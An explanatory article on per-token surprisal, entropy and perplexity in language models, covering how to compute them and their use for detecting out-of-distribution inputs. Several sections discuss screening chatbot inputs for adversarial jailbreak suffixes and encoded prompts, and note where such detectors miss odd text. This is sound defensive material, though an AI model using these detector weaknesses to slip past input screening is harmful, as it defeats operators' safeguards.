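# Per-token surprisal as a signal for out-of-distribution inputs in language models, and how to visualise it

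## Tokens, surprisal and what it means for an input to be out of distribution

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next token, or small piece of text, is given everything before it. Chatbots write their answers by drawing from these probabilities one token at a time, but a model can also compute them for text that somebody else wrote. A token's surprisal is a number that is higher the less probable the token was. Engineers and researchers use per-token surprisal to look for inputs that are "out of distribution", meaning that they come from a different source of text than some stated reference, such as the model's training data or the requests that a service normally receives. Surprisal works better for some references than for others.

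### How text becomes tokens and probabilities

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and predicts. It can be a word, part of a word, a symbol or a space with letters. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives two reasons why whole words work badly as tokens. First, word boundaries can be unclear. Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words, and the Chinese sentence for "Yao Ming reaches the finals" has three words by one standard and five by another. Second, vocabulary keeps growing with the amount of text, so any fixed list of words will be incomplete. Shakespeare used about 31,000 distinct words in 884,000 running words, while COCA, a large corpus of American English, has about 2 million distinct words in 440 million.

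Modern models avoid this problem by using subwords, fragments that can be combined to spell words absent from the training data. The standard method, byte-pair encoding, builds its vocabulary from letter sequences that occur often, so common words tend to stay whole and rare ones are split into parts. Since subwords can spell almost anything, an input that is new to a model is almost always a new sequence of tokens already in its vocabulary.

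Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to 1. Jurafsky and Martin ask what might follow "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...": "blue", "green" and "clear" are likely, "refrigerator" is not. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a text begins "She put the kettle on the" and only three tokens can follow, with these invented probabilities:

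| Next token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Probability × surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| stove | 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.360 |
| table | 0.2 | 2.32 | 0.464 |
| shelf | 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.332 |

### Surprisal, entropy and perplexity

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For the token tₙ after the tokens t₁ to tₙ₋₁:

surprisal(tₙ) = −log₂ P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

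The surprisal is −log₂ 0.7, or 0.51 bits, if the next token is "stove" and 3.32 bits if it is "shelf". A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, and one with probability 0.001 has about 10 bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, clarifies that a model is "surprised" only in the information-theoretic sense. Katz also notes that a model assigns probability to an exact string, not to its meaning. "Paris" and "PARIS" therefore compete for the same probability mass, and a correct answer in an unusual spelling can look improbable.

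Entropy is the average surprisal over all the tokens that could come next, each weighted by its probability:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

In the kettle example, the last column of the table adds up to 1.16 bits, which is the entropy, or average surprisal, at that position. Entropy describes the position before the next token arrives, so we can compute it without knowing how the sentence continued. It would be 0 if one token were certain and 1.58 bits, the maximum for three tokens, if all were equally likely. The surprisal of "table" (2.32 bits) is above the average for that position, and the surprisal of "stove" (0.51 bits) is below it.

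Perplexity turns the surprisals of a whole text into one number. It is the exponential of the average surprisal in nats (or, equally, 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits):

perplexity = exp( (1/N) Σ surprisal(tₙ) )

where N is the number of tokens. Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, a set of university lecture slides, writes the same quantity as the Nth root of the inverse probability of the text. To see that the two agree, take a text of three successive tokens to which a model happened to give the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their product is 0.014, the inverse of that is about 71.4, and its cube root is 4.15. The average surprisal is 2.05 bits, and 2 to that power is again 4.15. On average the text was as hard to predict as a choice among roughly four equally likely tokens at every step. The single figure hides the order of the tokens, and with it the place where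 anything odd occurred.

### Origins in information theory and the study of reading

All three quantities go back to the engineer Claude Shannon. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) describes a source of messages as a process that chooses one symbol after another, with probabilities that depend on the earlier choices. This is a fair description of a language model too. Shannon preferred a logarithmic measure partly because it makes information additive, so that two punched cards hold twice as much as one. For the same reason, the surprisals of the tokens in a passage sum to the surprisal of the whole passage. Shannon treated the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineering problem, and surprisal doesn't measure meaning either, so a false or dangerous sentence can have low surprisal.

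In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon also tested a human predictor. A person guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter and was given the right letter after each miss. The person guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly, and the misses fell mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where a sentence has more ways to continue. Shannon printed the passage with a line below it showing a dash for each correct guess and the letter itself for each miss, an early visualisation of predictability at each position in a text. From experiments of this sort, he estimated that ordinary literary English carries about one bit per letter, given up to 100 letters of context, compared with 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely and independent. Newspapers, scientific writing and poetry were generally somewhat harder to guess, so even a good predictor finds some kinds of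 normal text less predictable than others.

Psycholinguists have used surprisal to model reading difficulty. In *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (2001), Hale proposed that the time a reader spends on a word is proportional to its surprisal given the preceding words, and computed surprisal from a small, partly hand-built probabilistic grammar. The test case was "the horse raced past the barn fell", which misleads most English speakers because they take "raced" for the main verb. Under that grammar, no word before "fell" has a surprisal above 1 bit, but "fell" has 5.9 bits because it rules out the far more probable reading. These values are predictions, not measurements of readers. Later studies found that surprisal correlates with reading times in some cases, though Katz describes the matter as still under debate.

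### Three meanings of "out of distribution"

The horse sentence contains only common words, and any large collection of English writing about linguistics will include it. Whether it is "out of distribution" depends on what it is compared with, and writers on language models use the phrase for at least three different comparisons.

An input can be compared with the pretraining data, the large body of text on which a model first learns to predict tokens. This is close to the standard definition, which the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives as identifying inputs that differ from the training distribution. Another survey, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), counts a switch to a different language or to highly specialised jargon among the severe shifts, which can make a model's performance fall abruptly. An example would be a page of weather notes in a private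 shorthand that the writer invented last week.

It is hard to say which inputs count as out of distribution. If a model was trained on much of the web, its training data includes many languages, most trades' jargon and a great deal of garbled text, and hardly anyone outside its developer can search that data to check what it contains. Exact novelty isn't a useful criterion either. "The lighthouse keeper lent his second-best umbrella to a visiting cellist" has probably never appeared anywhere, yet it is ordinary English and a model will handle it without difficulty. Defining the category would require a measure of how far an input is from the training text, and there is no obvious single choice.

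Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, dealt with this by building a model whose training data they did know. They trained a small network of 25 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that the model GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no typing errors. Its tokens were single characters, so that a misspelling could not change the way a word split into tokens. In that closed world a typo is unfamiliar by construction. When the researchers put one into every word, the number of distinct internal features active in the network rose by nearly 30%. (Their signal comes from inside the network and is not surprisal.)

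They then tested full-sized models. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, when 5% of the words in the questions had typos. This is a good reason to care about odd inputs, but weaker evidence that typos lie outside Llama's training data, because the web is full of them. A model can do badly on a kind of text that was common in its training data, and the toy experiment is persuasive because it rules out that possibility.

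An input can also be compared with the data that a system was tuned or deployed for. A request for a lentil soup recipe is outside the scope of an airline's booking assistant, even though recipes are among the most familiar texts on the web. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) study how a system can decide whether a request falls within a specialised agent's scope or should be sent elsewhere. They call the older boundary, between what a model has and has not trained on, "blurry" for large language models. The boundary of a service is easier to draw because its operator can collect examples of the requests it is meant to serve. The distinctions can still be fine, however, and their method did much worse with the smaller of their two test models on CLINC150, a set of user requests divided into 150 narrow intents.

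In the third sense, a piece of text is out of distribution when it doesn't fit its own context. *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, an essay written for a course on AI safety, gives a harmless example: "A long time ago, in a galaxy somewhat far away". "Somewhat" is a common word, and the sentence is an ordinary input for a general-purpose assistant. The word is odd only because "far" is the likely continuation at that point for nearly every reader and model. A plot of surprisal placed below the sentence makes the odd word immediately visible.

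Surprisal directly measures only this third sense, because the formula conditions on the preceding tokens and nothing else about the input. It is a less reliable sign that an input differs from the pretraining data. Text in unfamiliar jargon usually contains many improbable tokens, which raise the average surprisal, but so does a list of surnames, and low surprisal does not prove that the model was trained on similar text. Training still affects every surprisal value because it determines the model's probabilities. For example, a model that had not been trained on the opening of *Star Wars* would probably assign a lower probability to "far".

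A single model's surprisal can be nearly useless for detecting inputs that are out of distribution in the deployment sense, because the soup recipe is fluent and predictable. Comparing two models helps. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes a method that takes the likelihood ratio between a pretrained model and a version of it fine-tuned on in-scope text. The logarithm of this ratio is the difference between the two models' surprisals. With invented numbers, a question about baggage might average 3 bits per token under the pretrained model and 2 under the fine-tuned one, while the recipe averages 3 under both. The one-bit drop marks the baggage question as in scope. Shaheen and Mendelson treat this ratio as the strongest existing method and compare their own method with it.

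### Who uses the signal, and how they score a detector

The most pressing use of surprisal is to screen chatbot inputs before the model answers them. The best-known targets are adversarial suffixes, strings added to a request to make a model comply. Early machine-generated suffixes look like gibberish, and according to *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, Alon and Kamfonas found in 2023 that they had extremely high perplexity compared with normal text. People who assemble training data use the same scores to discard garbled pages, often with a small model that takes little compute to run. People who write or debug prompts can look for tokens that stand out, and may find a misspelt name or a fragment pasted in by mistake. Unlike automatic filtering, this doesn't require a threshold.

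Two measures describe how well a detector tells abnormal inputs from normal ones. The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that the detector wrongly flags at the chosen threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises how well the detector ranks inputs across all possible thresholds. It is the chance that a random abnormal input scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

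A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. In one of Shaheen and Mendelson's analyses, a simple version of their detector, which scores internal features rather than surprisal, reached an average AUROC of 0.92 over twelve pairs of datasets. At the threshold that gave a true positive rate of 95%, its false positive rate was 39%. If out-of-scope requests count as the positives, a service using that threshold would reject about four in ten in-scope requests. When abnormal inputs are rare, even a much lower false positive rate can make most alarms false. If 100 of 100,000 requests are abnormal and a filter catches all of them with a false positive rate of 1%, it will also flag 999 normal requests, so about ten of every eleven alarms will be false.

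## How to measure the surprisal of every token in an input

To measure surprisal, a program needs a tokeniser and a language model that gives access to its probabilities. It splits the input into tokens, runs them through the model once, and looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

```
tokens = [start_of_text] + tokenise(text)
scores = model(tokens)                       # one forward pass, one row per position
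for i = 2 to length(tokens):
    probabilities = softmax(scores[i - 1])   # the prediction for position i
    surprisal[i] = -log2(probabilities[tokens[i]])
```

A forward pass runs the tokens through the network once and produces a raw score at each position for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores at each position into probabilities that sum to 1. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a common model for this. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *GPT-2*, each token in the model can attend only to the tokens before it. One pass can therefore predict the next token at every position without using that token. A 500-token input can be scored in one pass, although generating that many tokens normally takes 500 passes.

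Most software uses natural logarithms, so a program has to divide the surprisal by 0.693 to get bits. Computing the logarithm of the softmax in one step also avoids a rounding problem. If the softmax is computed first, a very small probability can round to zero, which makes its surprisal infinite.

### Lining up predictions with tokens

The index i − 1 is the easiest part to get wrong. The row at each position predicts the next token, so a token's surprisal has to come from the row before it. In "She put the kettle on the stove", if the row at the second "the" gives "stove" a probability of 0.7, the surprisal of "stove" is 0.51 bits. A program that used the row at "stove" would measure how likely a second "stove" is to follow the first, and most of its values would be far too high.

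Some software makes this shift itself. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* explains that a user of the Transformers library can pass the same tokens as input and labels, and the model shifts the labels by one position internally. Labels that the user has already shifted by hand are therefore shifted twice. The library returns the average loss over all the tokens, so a program that needs a value for each token has to calculate it from the rows of scores.

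Without a start-of-text token, an input of N tokens gives N − 1 surprisal values, because the model makes no prediction for the first token. Many models were trained with a special token that marks the start of a document or the boundary between two documents. If the program puts this token first, the model also makes a prediction for the first real token. Only some tokenisers add it automatically, and it can change the next few values too. Even with it, values at the start of a text tend to be high because the model has little context.

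### Inputs longer than the context window

A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. GPT-2's context window is 1,024 tokens, but a recent model's can be about a thousand times longer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens for the model of that name. A small scoring model may therefore have to process an input in pieces even when the answering model can process it all at once.

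The simplest method is to cut the text into separate chunks of 1,024 tokens, but the model then starts each chunk without any context. Hugging Face recommends overlapping windows instead. In its example, a window of 1,024 tokens moves forward by 512 at a time. The first window covers tokens 1 to 1,024, and the model scores all but the first token. The second covers tokens 513 to 1,536, but the model scores only tokens 1,025 to 1,536 and uses the earlier ones as context. The code gives these context tokens the label −100, which the loss calculation ignores. After the first window, every scored token has at least 512 tokens of context.

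Hugging Face ran both versions with GPT-2 Large on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles. Separate chunks gave a perplexity of 19.44 and overlapping windows gave 16.44. These are averages of about 4.28 and 4.04 bits per token, so changing only the windows lowered the average by almost a quarter of a bit. When the goal is to find odd passages, the higher average is less of a problem than the runs of high values that separate chunks can produce every 1,024 tokens, regardless of what the text says. Moving the window one token at a time would give each token the fullest possible context, but it requires a separate forward pass for every token.

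### Choosing the scoring model

Surprisal depends on the scoring model's training as well as on the text, so a threshold chosen for one model doesn't carry over to another. Average surprisal per token isn't comparable between models with different tokenisers, because they split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models both give a 40-character sentence a total surprisal of 30 bits. If one splits it into ten tokens and the other into eight, the averages are 3 and 3.75 bits per token. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead gives 0.75 bits per character for both.

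The model that will answer the input is an obvious candidate for scoring it. Its surprisal values measure how improbable each token is under the system the operator wants to protect. The model already has to run a forward pass over the input before responding, so scoring adds little computation for whoever runs it. However, every update to the model changes the values, so the operator has to choose the threshold again.

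A small separate model such as GPT-2 runs on an ordinary computer and stays the same for years. Its main weakness is how little it has learned. GPT-2 was trained on 40 GB of mostly English text, and it gives low probabilities to recent names, much program code and most text in other languages, all of which can cause false positives. This weakness is occasionally useful, since a larger model may have learned to predict text in a common cipher fairly well, while GPT-2 would give nearly every token a low probability. Some methods compare the scores of two models.

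### Base models and chat-tuned models

A base model is trained only to predict text. To make a chat model, developers train it further on example conversations and then, usually, on judgements about which answers are better. Both this further training and the format in which a chat model receives a user's message can change the probabilities the model assigns to that message.

A chat model normally receives a message inside a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that mark who is speaking. A system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, often comes first. All of these tokens are context, so they affect the surprisal of the message. In an invented example, "lentils" in "How long should lentils simmer?" might have 12 bits if the question stands alone, 7 bits after a system prompt about cooking and 13 bits after one about airline bookings. Including the system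 prompt could therefore help to show whether a request is in scope. Leaving out the template means that the chat model reads the message in a format that was rare during its tuning. The normal messages that set the threshold need the same context as the messages under test. The template's own tokens should not count towards the score.

When developers tune a model on conversations, they usually compute the loss only on the assistant's replies, masking the user's messages much as the overlapping windows mask their context tokens. The model reads these messages but is not trained to predict them, so its ability to do so comes from pretraining and may have deteriorated since. Training on people's judgements about answers can distort the probabilities further. It rewards the answers people prefer, regardless of how common their wording is, and can concentrate probability on a few phrasings. Other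 phrasings then have high surprisal even if people use them often.

A base model is therefore the safer default for scoring what users write. The difference will vary with the models and the messages, and an operator can measure it by scoring the same sample of normal messages with the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) found that perplexity from three small models did not clearly separate ordinary prompts from encoded ones. At least two of the three were instruction-tuned, but the comparison didn't include their base versions, so it can't show whether tuning was responsible.

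### Which tools and services return probabilities for input tokens

In late 2026, the choice of scoring model depends heavily on access. Anyone who can download a model's weights can compute surprisal for any input. The Transformers library gives the rows of scores directly. vLLM, a widely used program for serving open models, has a `prompt_logprobs` setting that returns the log-probability of each token in the prompt (vLLM forum, *What is the purpose of prompt logprobs?*). The stored entries also include each token's rank among the possible next tokens, according to vLLM's code reference.

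Another thread on the same forum, *Given a completion text for a fixed prompt text*, adds that vLLM computes these values before it applies temperature, which controls how random the choice of output tokens is. Changing the temperature therefore doesn't change an input's surprisal. Chat requests can return prompt-token probabilities too. *OpenAI-Compatible API with Logprobs*, from the documentation of the AI chip maker FuriosaAI, has an example that asks for the probabilities of prompt tokens and output tokens in a single chat request. It describes the prompt-token option as a vLLM extension and the output-token option as standard in OpenAI's interface.

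OpenAI's service used to offer both. Its older Completions interface could return log-probabilities for the prompt, but in 2023 OpenAI labelled it "legacy" and said it had no plans to release new models on it. The base models babbage-002 and davinci-002 kept the feature longest. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed 28 September 2026 as their shutdown date. A later OpenAI list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes them, which suggests that they closed on schedule.

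OpenAI's documentation for the current Responses interface describes an option to include log-probabilities "with assistant messages", meaning the model's output. This option works only for some models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users obtained log-probabilities for output from models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, in some cases with reasoning explicitly switched off. Requests often failed when users also asked for several alternative tokens at each position. For other GPT-5 models, one user quoted an error message stating that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities.

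OpenAI lists reasoning settings from "low" to "max" for GPT-6 Astra, with no "none" option, and states that GPT-6.1 Sol does not support "none" either. If the same restriction applies to these models, they won't return log-probabilities even for their own output. The older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which have no reasoning mode, will close on 14 January 2027.

Anthropic lets developers use its Claude models through OpenAI's software, but a 2025 version of its compatibility table lists the log-probability field as ignored. According to a newer version of the guide, most unsupported fields produce no error. A program that requests log-probabilities could therefore receive a normal answer without them and without any warning. Gemini's OpenAI-compatible interface had a similar gap, according to an undated reply in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum.

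A developer who builds on one of these closed services therefore usually has to score inputs with a separate open model. The company that runs the closed model can still use that model's own probabilities.

### From tokens to words

People who inspect a text usually want a value for each word. Because surprisals add up, the surprisal of "matron" is the sum of the values for its tokens, " mat" and "ron". (A tokeniser could also have split the word in another way, and strictly its probability is the sum over all possible splits. Scoring programs nearly always use only the split that the tokeniser produces.)

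Adding up the surprisals of a word's tokens gives a subtly wrong surprisal for the word in most current models, because their tokenisers attach the space before a word to the word's first token. The probability of " mat" therefore doesn't include the probability that the word ends there. Oh and Schuler (2024) show in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* that word probabilities can then add up to more than 1. For example, if " mat" is certain to come next and "ron" is certain to follow it, this method gives both "mat" and "matron" a probability of 1.

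Their main example compares "I was a matron in France" with "I was a mat in France". "Matron" is the more plausible word, but its probability can never be higher than that of " mat", because " mat" is its first token. Part of the surprisal of the word "mat" is instead counted at the next word, "in", because the model assigns a high probability to "ron" after " mat".

As an invented example, suppose that " mat" has a probability of 0.01 after "I was a". After " mat", the token "ron" has a probability of 0.95, and all the tokens that begin with a space together have a probability of 0.04, including 0.01 for " in". For simplicity, assume that a new word always begins after "a", "matron" and "in".

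| Word | Sum of its tokens' surprisals (bits) | Surprisal after the correction (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| matron | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| mat | 6.6 | 11.3 |
| in (after "mat") | 6.6 | 2.0 |

The simple sum makes "mat" look slightly more expected than "matron" and makes a harmless "in" look odd. The correction counts the space after a word as part of that word:

P(word) = P(its tokens) × P(a new word begins after it) ÷ P(a new word begins before it)

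All three probabilities depend on the preceding text. The end of the text counts as the beginning of a new word. A program finds the probability that a new word begins by adding up the probabilities of all tokens that start with a space. The rows from the original forward pass already contain these probabilities, so the correction needs no second pass.

Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derived the same correction independently. In their example, "She saw the mark", the uncorrected probability of "mark" also includes the probability of longer words such as "marker". They note that the uncorrected method is right for tokenisers that mark the end of every word. The tokenisers of the GPT models, Pythia and Mistral mark the beginnings instead, so they need the correction. The first word of a text usually has no space before it and needs a slightly different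 correction. The set of tokens that can begin a word also depends on what counts as a word. If the "'s" in "word's" counts as a separate word, that set has to include tokens that start with an apostrophe.

The correction had modest effects on models of human reading in both papers. Pimentel and Meister repeated earlier analyses and reached the same conclusions. They found that corrected surprisal predicted reading times slightly better on four English datasets. The improvement was significant for only a few individual models, but it was significant when they pooled all of them. Oh and Schuler found slightly worse predictions on two of the same datasets, and they suspect the results differ because the two teams used different statistical models.

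The correction matters to people who inspect single words because it can change which word looks odd in an annotated text. Oh and Schuler expect the largest changes at the boundaries of phrases and clauses, where a model is likely to predict a punctuation mark. In one of their test sentences, the models give a comma a high probability after "room", but the next word is "turned". The simple method assigns the surprisal from the missing comma to "turned", while the corrected method assigns it to "room". The correction makes almost no difference to the perplexity of a whole text, because it only moves surprisal from one word to its neighbour. In the invented example, "mat in" totals 13.3 bits with either method.

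### Misspelt text, encoded text and characters per token

A word's spelling affects how many surprisal values it has. A common word such as "kettle" may be a single token, but the tokeniser has to split the misspelling "kettlle" into fragments. If a word's total surprisal is 24 bits, a single token would have all 24 bits, while four fragments would average 6 bits each. A detector that averages surprisal per token can therefore miss a strange word that is split into many fragments.

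The number of fragments is itself a sign of unusual text, and a program can count them without computing any probabilities. Zychlinski and Kainan built a filter that flags a prompt if its average number of characters per token falls below a threshold. Byte-pair encoding keeps only frequent strings whole, so encoded text, such as ciphertext, breaks into short fragments. In one of their examples, a 613-character passage of English takes 128 tokens with GPT-4o's tokeniser, or 4.8 characters per token. After a cipher shifts every letter three places along the alphabet, the passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

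To test the filter, they took about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets and encoded each in five ways: with the letter-shifting cipher, in binary code, in Base64 (which writes data mostly as letters and digits), in reverse, and with digits in place of similar-looking letters. This gave about 120,000 prompts in total. The best thresholds lay between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token, depending on the tokeniser:

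| Tokeniser | Threshold (characters per token) | Accuracy over all encodings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% |

Reversed text was the hardest to recognise, but accuracy on it was at least 99.1%. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Zychlinski and Kainan chose the thresholds using the same prompts they report results for and mention no separate test set. Encoded prompts also outnumbered plain ones by about five to one. An accuracy of 99.8% means roughly 240 errors, and if all of them were plain prompts misclassified as encoded, the false positive rate would be about 1.2%.

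The filter worked on inputs as short as about three tokens, so it could be applied to a small window moving along a longer prompt to find an encoded fragment inside ordinary text. Zychlinski and Kainan illustrate this with a five-token window, but their accuracy figures are for fully encoded prompts.

Ordinary Chinese and Arabic, like encoded text, have few characters per token, so the threshold that works for English does not separate them from encoded text. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore also run GPT-2's tokeniser, which often splits one Chinese character into several tokens. Decoding each token separately produces pieces that are longer in total than the original text, whereas the two lengths are equal for English and for the encodings tested. The filter can use this difference to identify Chinese and Arabic prompts and treat them separately, but the tests did not include encoded versions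 of those languages.

Zychlinski and Kainan conclude that their filter takes less compute than perplexity and is better at finding encoded text. It clearly takes less compute, since every language model has to tokenise its input anyway. The evidence that it is more accurate is weaker, because they give no accuracy figure for perplexity alone. They do plot the perplexities that their three small models gave to the plain and encoded prompts, and the two groups overlap until characters per token are added as a second measure. The filter responds only to how a text is spelt. In "A long time ago, in a galaxy somewhat far away", every word is common and correctly spelt, so the number of characters per token is normal, and finding "somewhat" still requires the model's probabilities.

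## Comparing surprisal with what was expected at that point

A token with a surprisal of 8 bits had a probability of 1 in 256. Whether that makes it odd depends on how probable the alternatives were. Suppose a story begins "My new neighbour's name is" and a model gives each of 256 names a probability of 1 in 256. (All probabilities in these examples are invented unless a source is named.) Each name has a surprisal of 8 bits, but none is odd. Suppose another story begins "Once upon a" and the model gives "time" a probability of 255 in 256 and "hill" a probability of 1 in 256. "Hill" also has a surprisal of 8 bits, but almost any reader would find it odd.

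Surprisal alone can't separate these two cases. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, which can come from the same model's predictions for the other tokens at that position or from a second model's prediction for the same token.

### Excess surprisal

Excess surprisal uses the entropy at the position as its baseline:

excess(tₙ) = surprisal(tₙ) − Hₙ

where Hₙ is the entropy of the model's prediction for position n. After "My new neighbour's name is", the entropy is 8 bits, so every name has an excess of 0. After "Once upon a", the entropy is only 0.04 bits, so "hill" has an excess of 7.96 bits. An excess below zero means that the token was easier to predict than the average for its position.

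If the next token is drawn from the model's own probabilities, the expected excess is exactly zero:

Σ p(x) (−log₂ p(x) − H) = H − H = 0

This holds at every position, so a long text sampled from a model's unaltered probabilities has an average excess close to zero. That is true of both a nursery rhyme and a list of surnames, although their average surprisal would be very different.

Many chatbot services instead lower the temperature or leave out unlikely tokens, which makes probable tokens more common and pushes the average excess below zero. If a program always picks the most probable token, the excess is never positive, because the lowest surprisal at a position can't be higher than the average.

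Training also brings the average excess close to zero on human-written text that resembles the training data. If the average were positive, multiplying all the model's raw scores by a number slightly below 1 would make its predictions less confident and lower its average surprisal. Training minimises average surprisal and can easily make this kind of change. A clearly positive average over a new text therefore suggests that the model's predictions were too confident for that text. However, an unfamiliar text can raise the entropy along with the surprisal, and then the excess doesn't reveal the shift.

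### Dividing by the spread

An excess of 3 bits is more remarkable at some positions than at others, because surprisal varies more among the possible tokens at some positions. The standardised version divides the excess by the standard deviation of surprisal at that position:

standardised excess(tₙ) = (surprisal(tₙ) − Hₙ) / σₙ

σₙ² = Σ p(x) (−log₂ p(x) − Hₙ)²

For "She put the kettle on the", where the entropy was 1.16 bits, the standard deviation is 1.01 bits:

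| Next token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Excess (bits) | Standardised excess | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stove | 0.7 | 0.51 | −0.64 | −0.63 | 1 |
| table | 0.2 | 2.32 | 1.17 | 1.15 | 2 |
| shelf | 0.1 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.13 | 3 |

The rarest token, "shelf", has an excess of 2.17 bits, or 2.1 standard deviations. The two numbers are close only because the standard deviation here is about 1 bit. After "Once upon a", the standard deviation is 0.50 bits, so the surprisal of "hill" is 16 standard deviations above the average.

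Standardising gives the most weight to positions where the model was almost certain. If "hill" had a probability of one in a million instead of 1 in 256, its excess would rise from 8 to about 20 bits, but its standardised excess would rise from 16 to 1,000. A few such tokens can dominate the average for a whole text. When all the possible tokens are equally likely, as with the 256 names, the standard deviation is zero, so the standardised excess is undefined.

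None of these measures requires another forward pass. The row of scores that gives a token's surprisal also gives the surprisal of every alternative:

```
logp = log2(softmax(scores[i - 1]))        # one value per possible token
entropy = -sum(2**logp * logp)
excess = -logp[tokens[i]] - entropy
spread = sqrt(sum(2**logp * (-logp - entropy)**2))
standardised = excess / spread             # undefined if spread is 0
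rank = 1 + count(logp > logp[tokens[i]])
```

### Rank among the alternatives

The last line computes the token's rank, its place in the list of all possible tokens from most to least probable. Rank is easy to explain, and it depends only on the order of the probabilities, so it's useful when a model's probabilities are poorly calibrated.

Rank ignores how much the tokens' probabilities differ. "Hill" looks unremarkable after "Once upon a" because it has rank 2, while an ordinary name can have rank 256 if 256 names are almost equally likely. Rank therefore gets both of the opening examples wrong, and excess surprisal gets both right.

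A measure between the two is the gap in surprisal between the token and the model's first choice. *Gap-K%* (2026) uses this gap to detect training data. For "shelf", it is 3.32 − 0.51 = 2.81 bits. The gap also works on the opening examples, where it is 0 bits for each name and about 8 for "hill". It can mislead when the first choice is much more likely than any other token but still unlikely to come next. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.3 and 5,000 others share the remaining 0.7 equally. Each of the 5,000 has a gap of 11.1 bits, although there is a 70% chance that one of them comes next. The entropy at that position is 9.5 bits, so their excess is only 3.3 bits.

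### The "surprise-surprise" score

*Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, Sandy Fraser's course essay with the "somewhat far away" example, proposes using excess surprisal to find adversarial suffixes. Fraser also published a demo on Hugging Face that computes this score with GPT-2. The demo dates from about January 2025, according to Fraser's Hugging Face account, and the essay is probably from around the same time. In the essay, Fraser acknowledges help from a version of Claude that Anthropic released in October 2024.

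*Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy* calls the score "surprise-surprise", or S₂, and defines it as

S₂ = (surprisal − entropy) / log |V|

where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, and the base-2 logarithm of that is 15.6, so an S₂ of 0.5 is an excess of 7.8 bits. Fraser reads values near 0 as normal, negative values as mundane and values near 1 as bizarre, and says that S₂ hardly ever exceeded 1 in practice.

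S₂ divides excess surprisal by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Since this divisor is the same for every token, S₂ ranks tokens in the same order as excess surprisal and would have the same AUROC. The division puts models with different vocabularies on a similar scale, but unlike the standardised excess, it doesn't adjust for the spread at each position.

The idea came from a chart of one attack prompt with surprisal and entropy drawn below the text. In the ordinary request at the start, the two lines rose and fell together. In the suffix, surprisal jumped while entropy stayed low. Fraser then compared the request and suffix parts of a set of attack prompts in box plots. The description of the figure gives these approximate centres, with entropy and surprisal also divided by log |V|:

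| Measure | Requests | Suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Surprisal | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| S₂ | −0.2 | 0.5 |

Fraser concludes that S₂ separates normal from adversarial tokens better than surprisal does. The two groups' centres are 0.7 apart for S₂ and 0.5 for surprisal, and the overlap for S₂ is minimal according to the figure's description.

However, the evidence for an improvement is weak. Median entropy is about the same in both groups, and subtracting the same amount from both can't move them further apart. The figures could still be consistent, because the median of a difference can differ from the difference between two medians, but they are rough enough that some of the gain could be rounding. The similar entropies also suggest that the suffixes have high excess mainly because their surprisal is high, and that the low entropy in the single chart isn't typical of them.

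S₂ could still help by narrowing the spread within each group. If surprisal and entropy rise together in normal text, subtracting one from the other removes variation unrelated to an attack. An AUROC for each measure on the same tokens would show whether this happens, but Fraser reports no AUROC, error rates or held-out test. The comparison used only GPT-2, and its normal text came from the requests inside attack prompts. A filter for a real service would have to handle ordinary messages that contain improbable tokens, such as names and program code. Fraser lists validation across models and contexts as future work.

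### Detecting training data

Researchers have developed closely related scores to determine whether a particular text, such as a copyrighted book or an exam, was in a language model's training data. They assume that a text has lower surprisal if the model has already trained on it. Unlike Fraser, they have published extensive tests of their methods.

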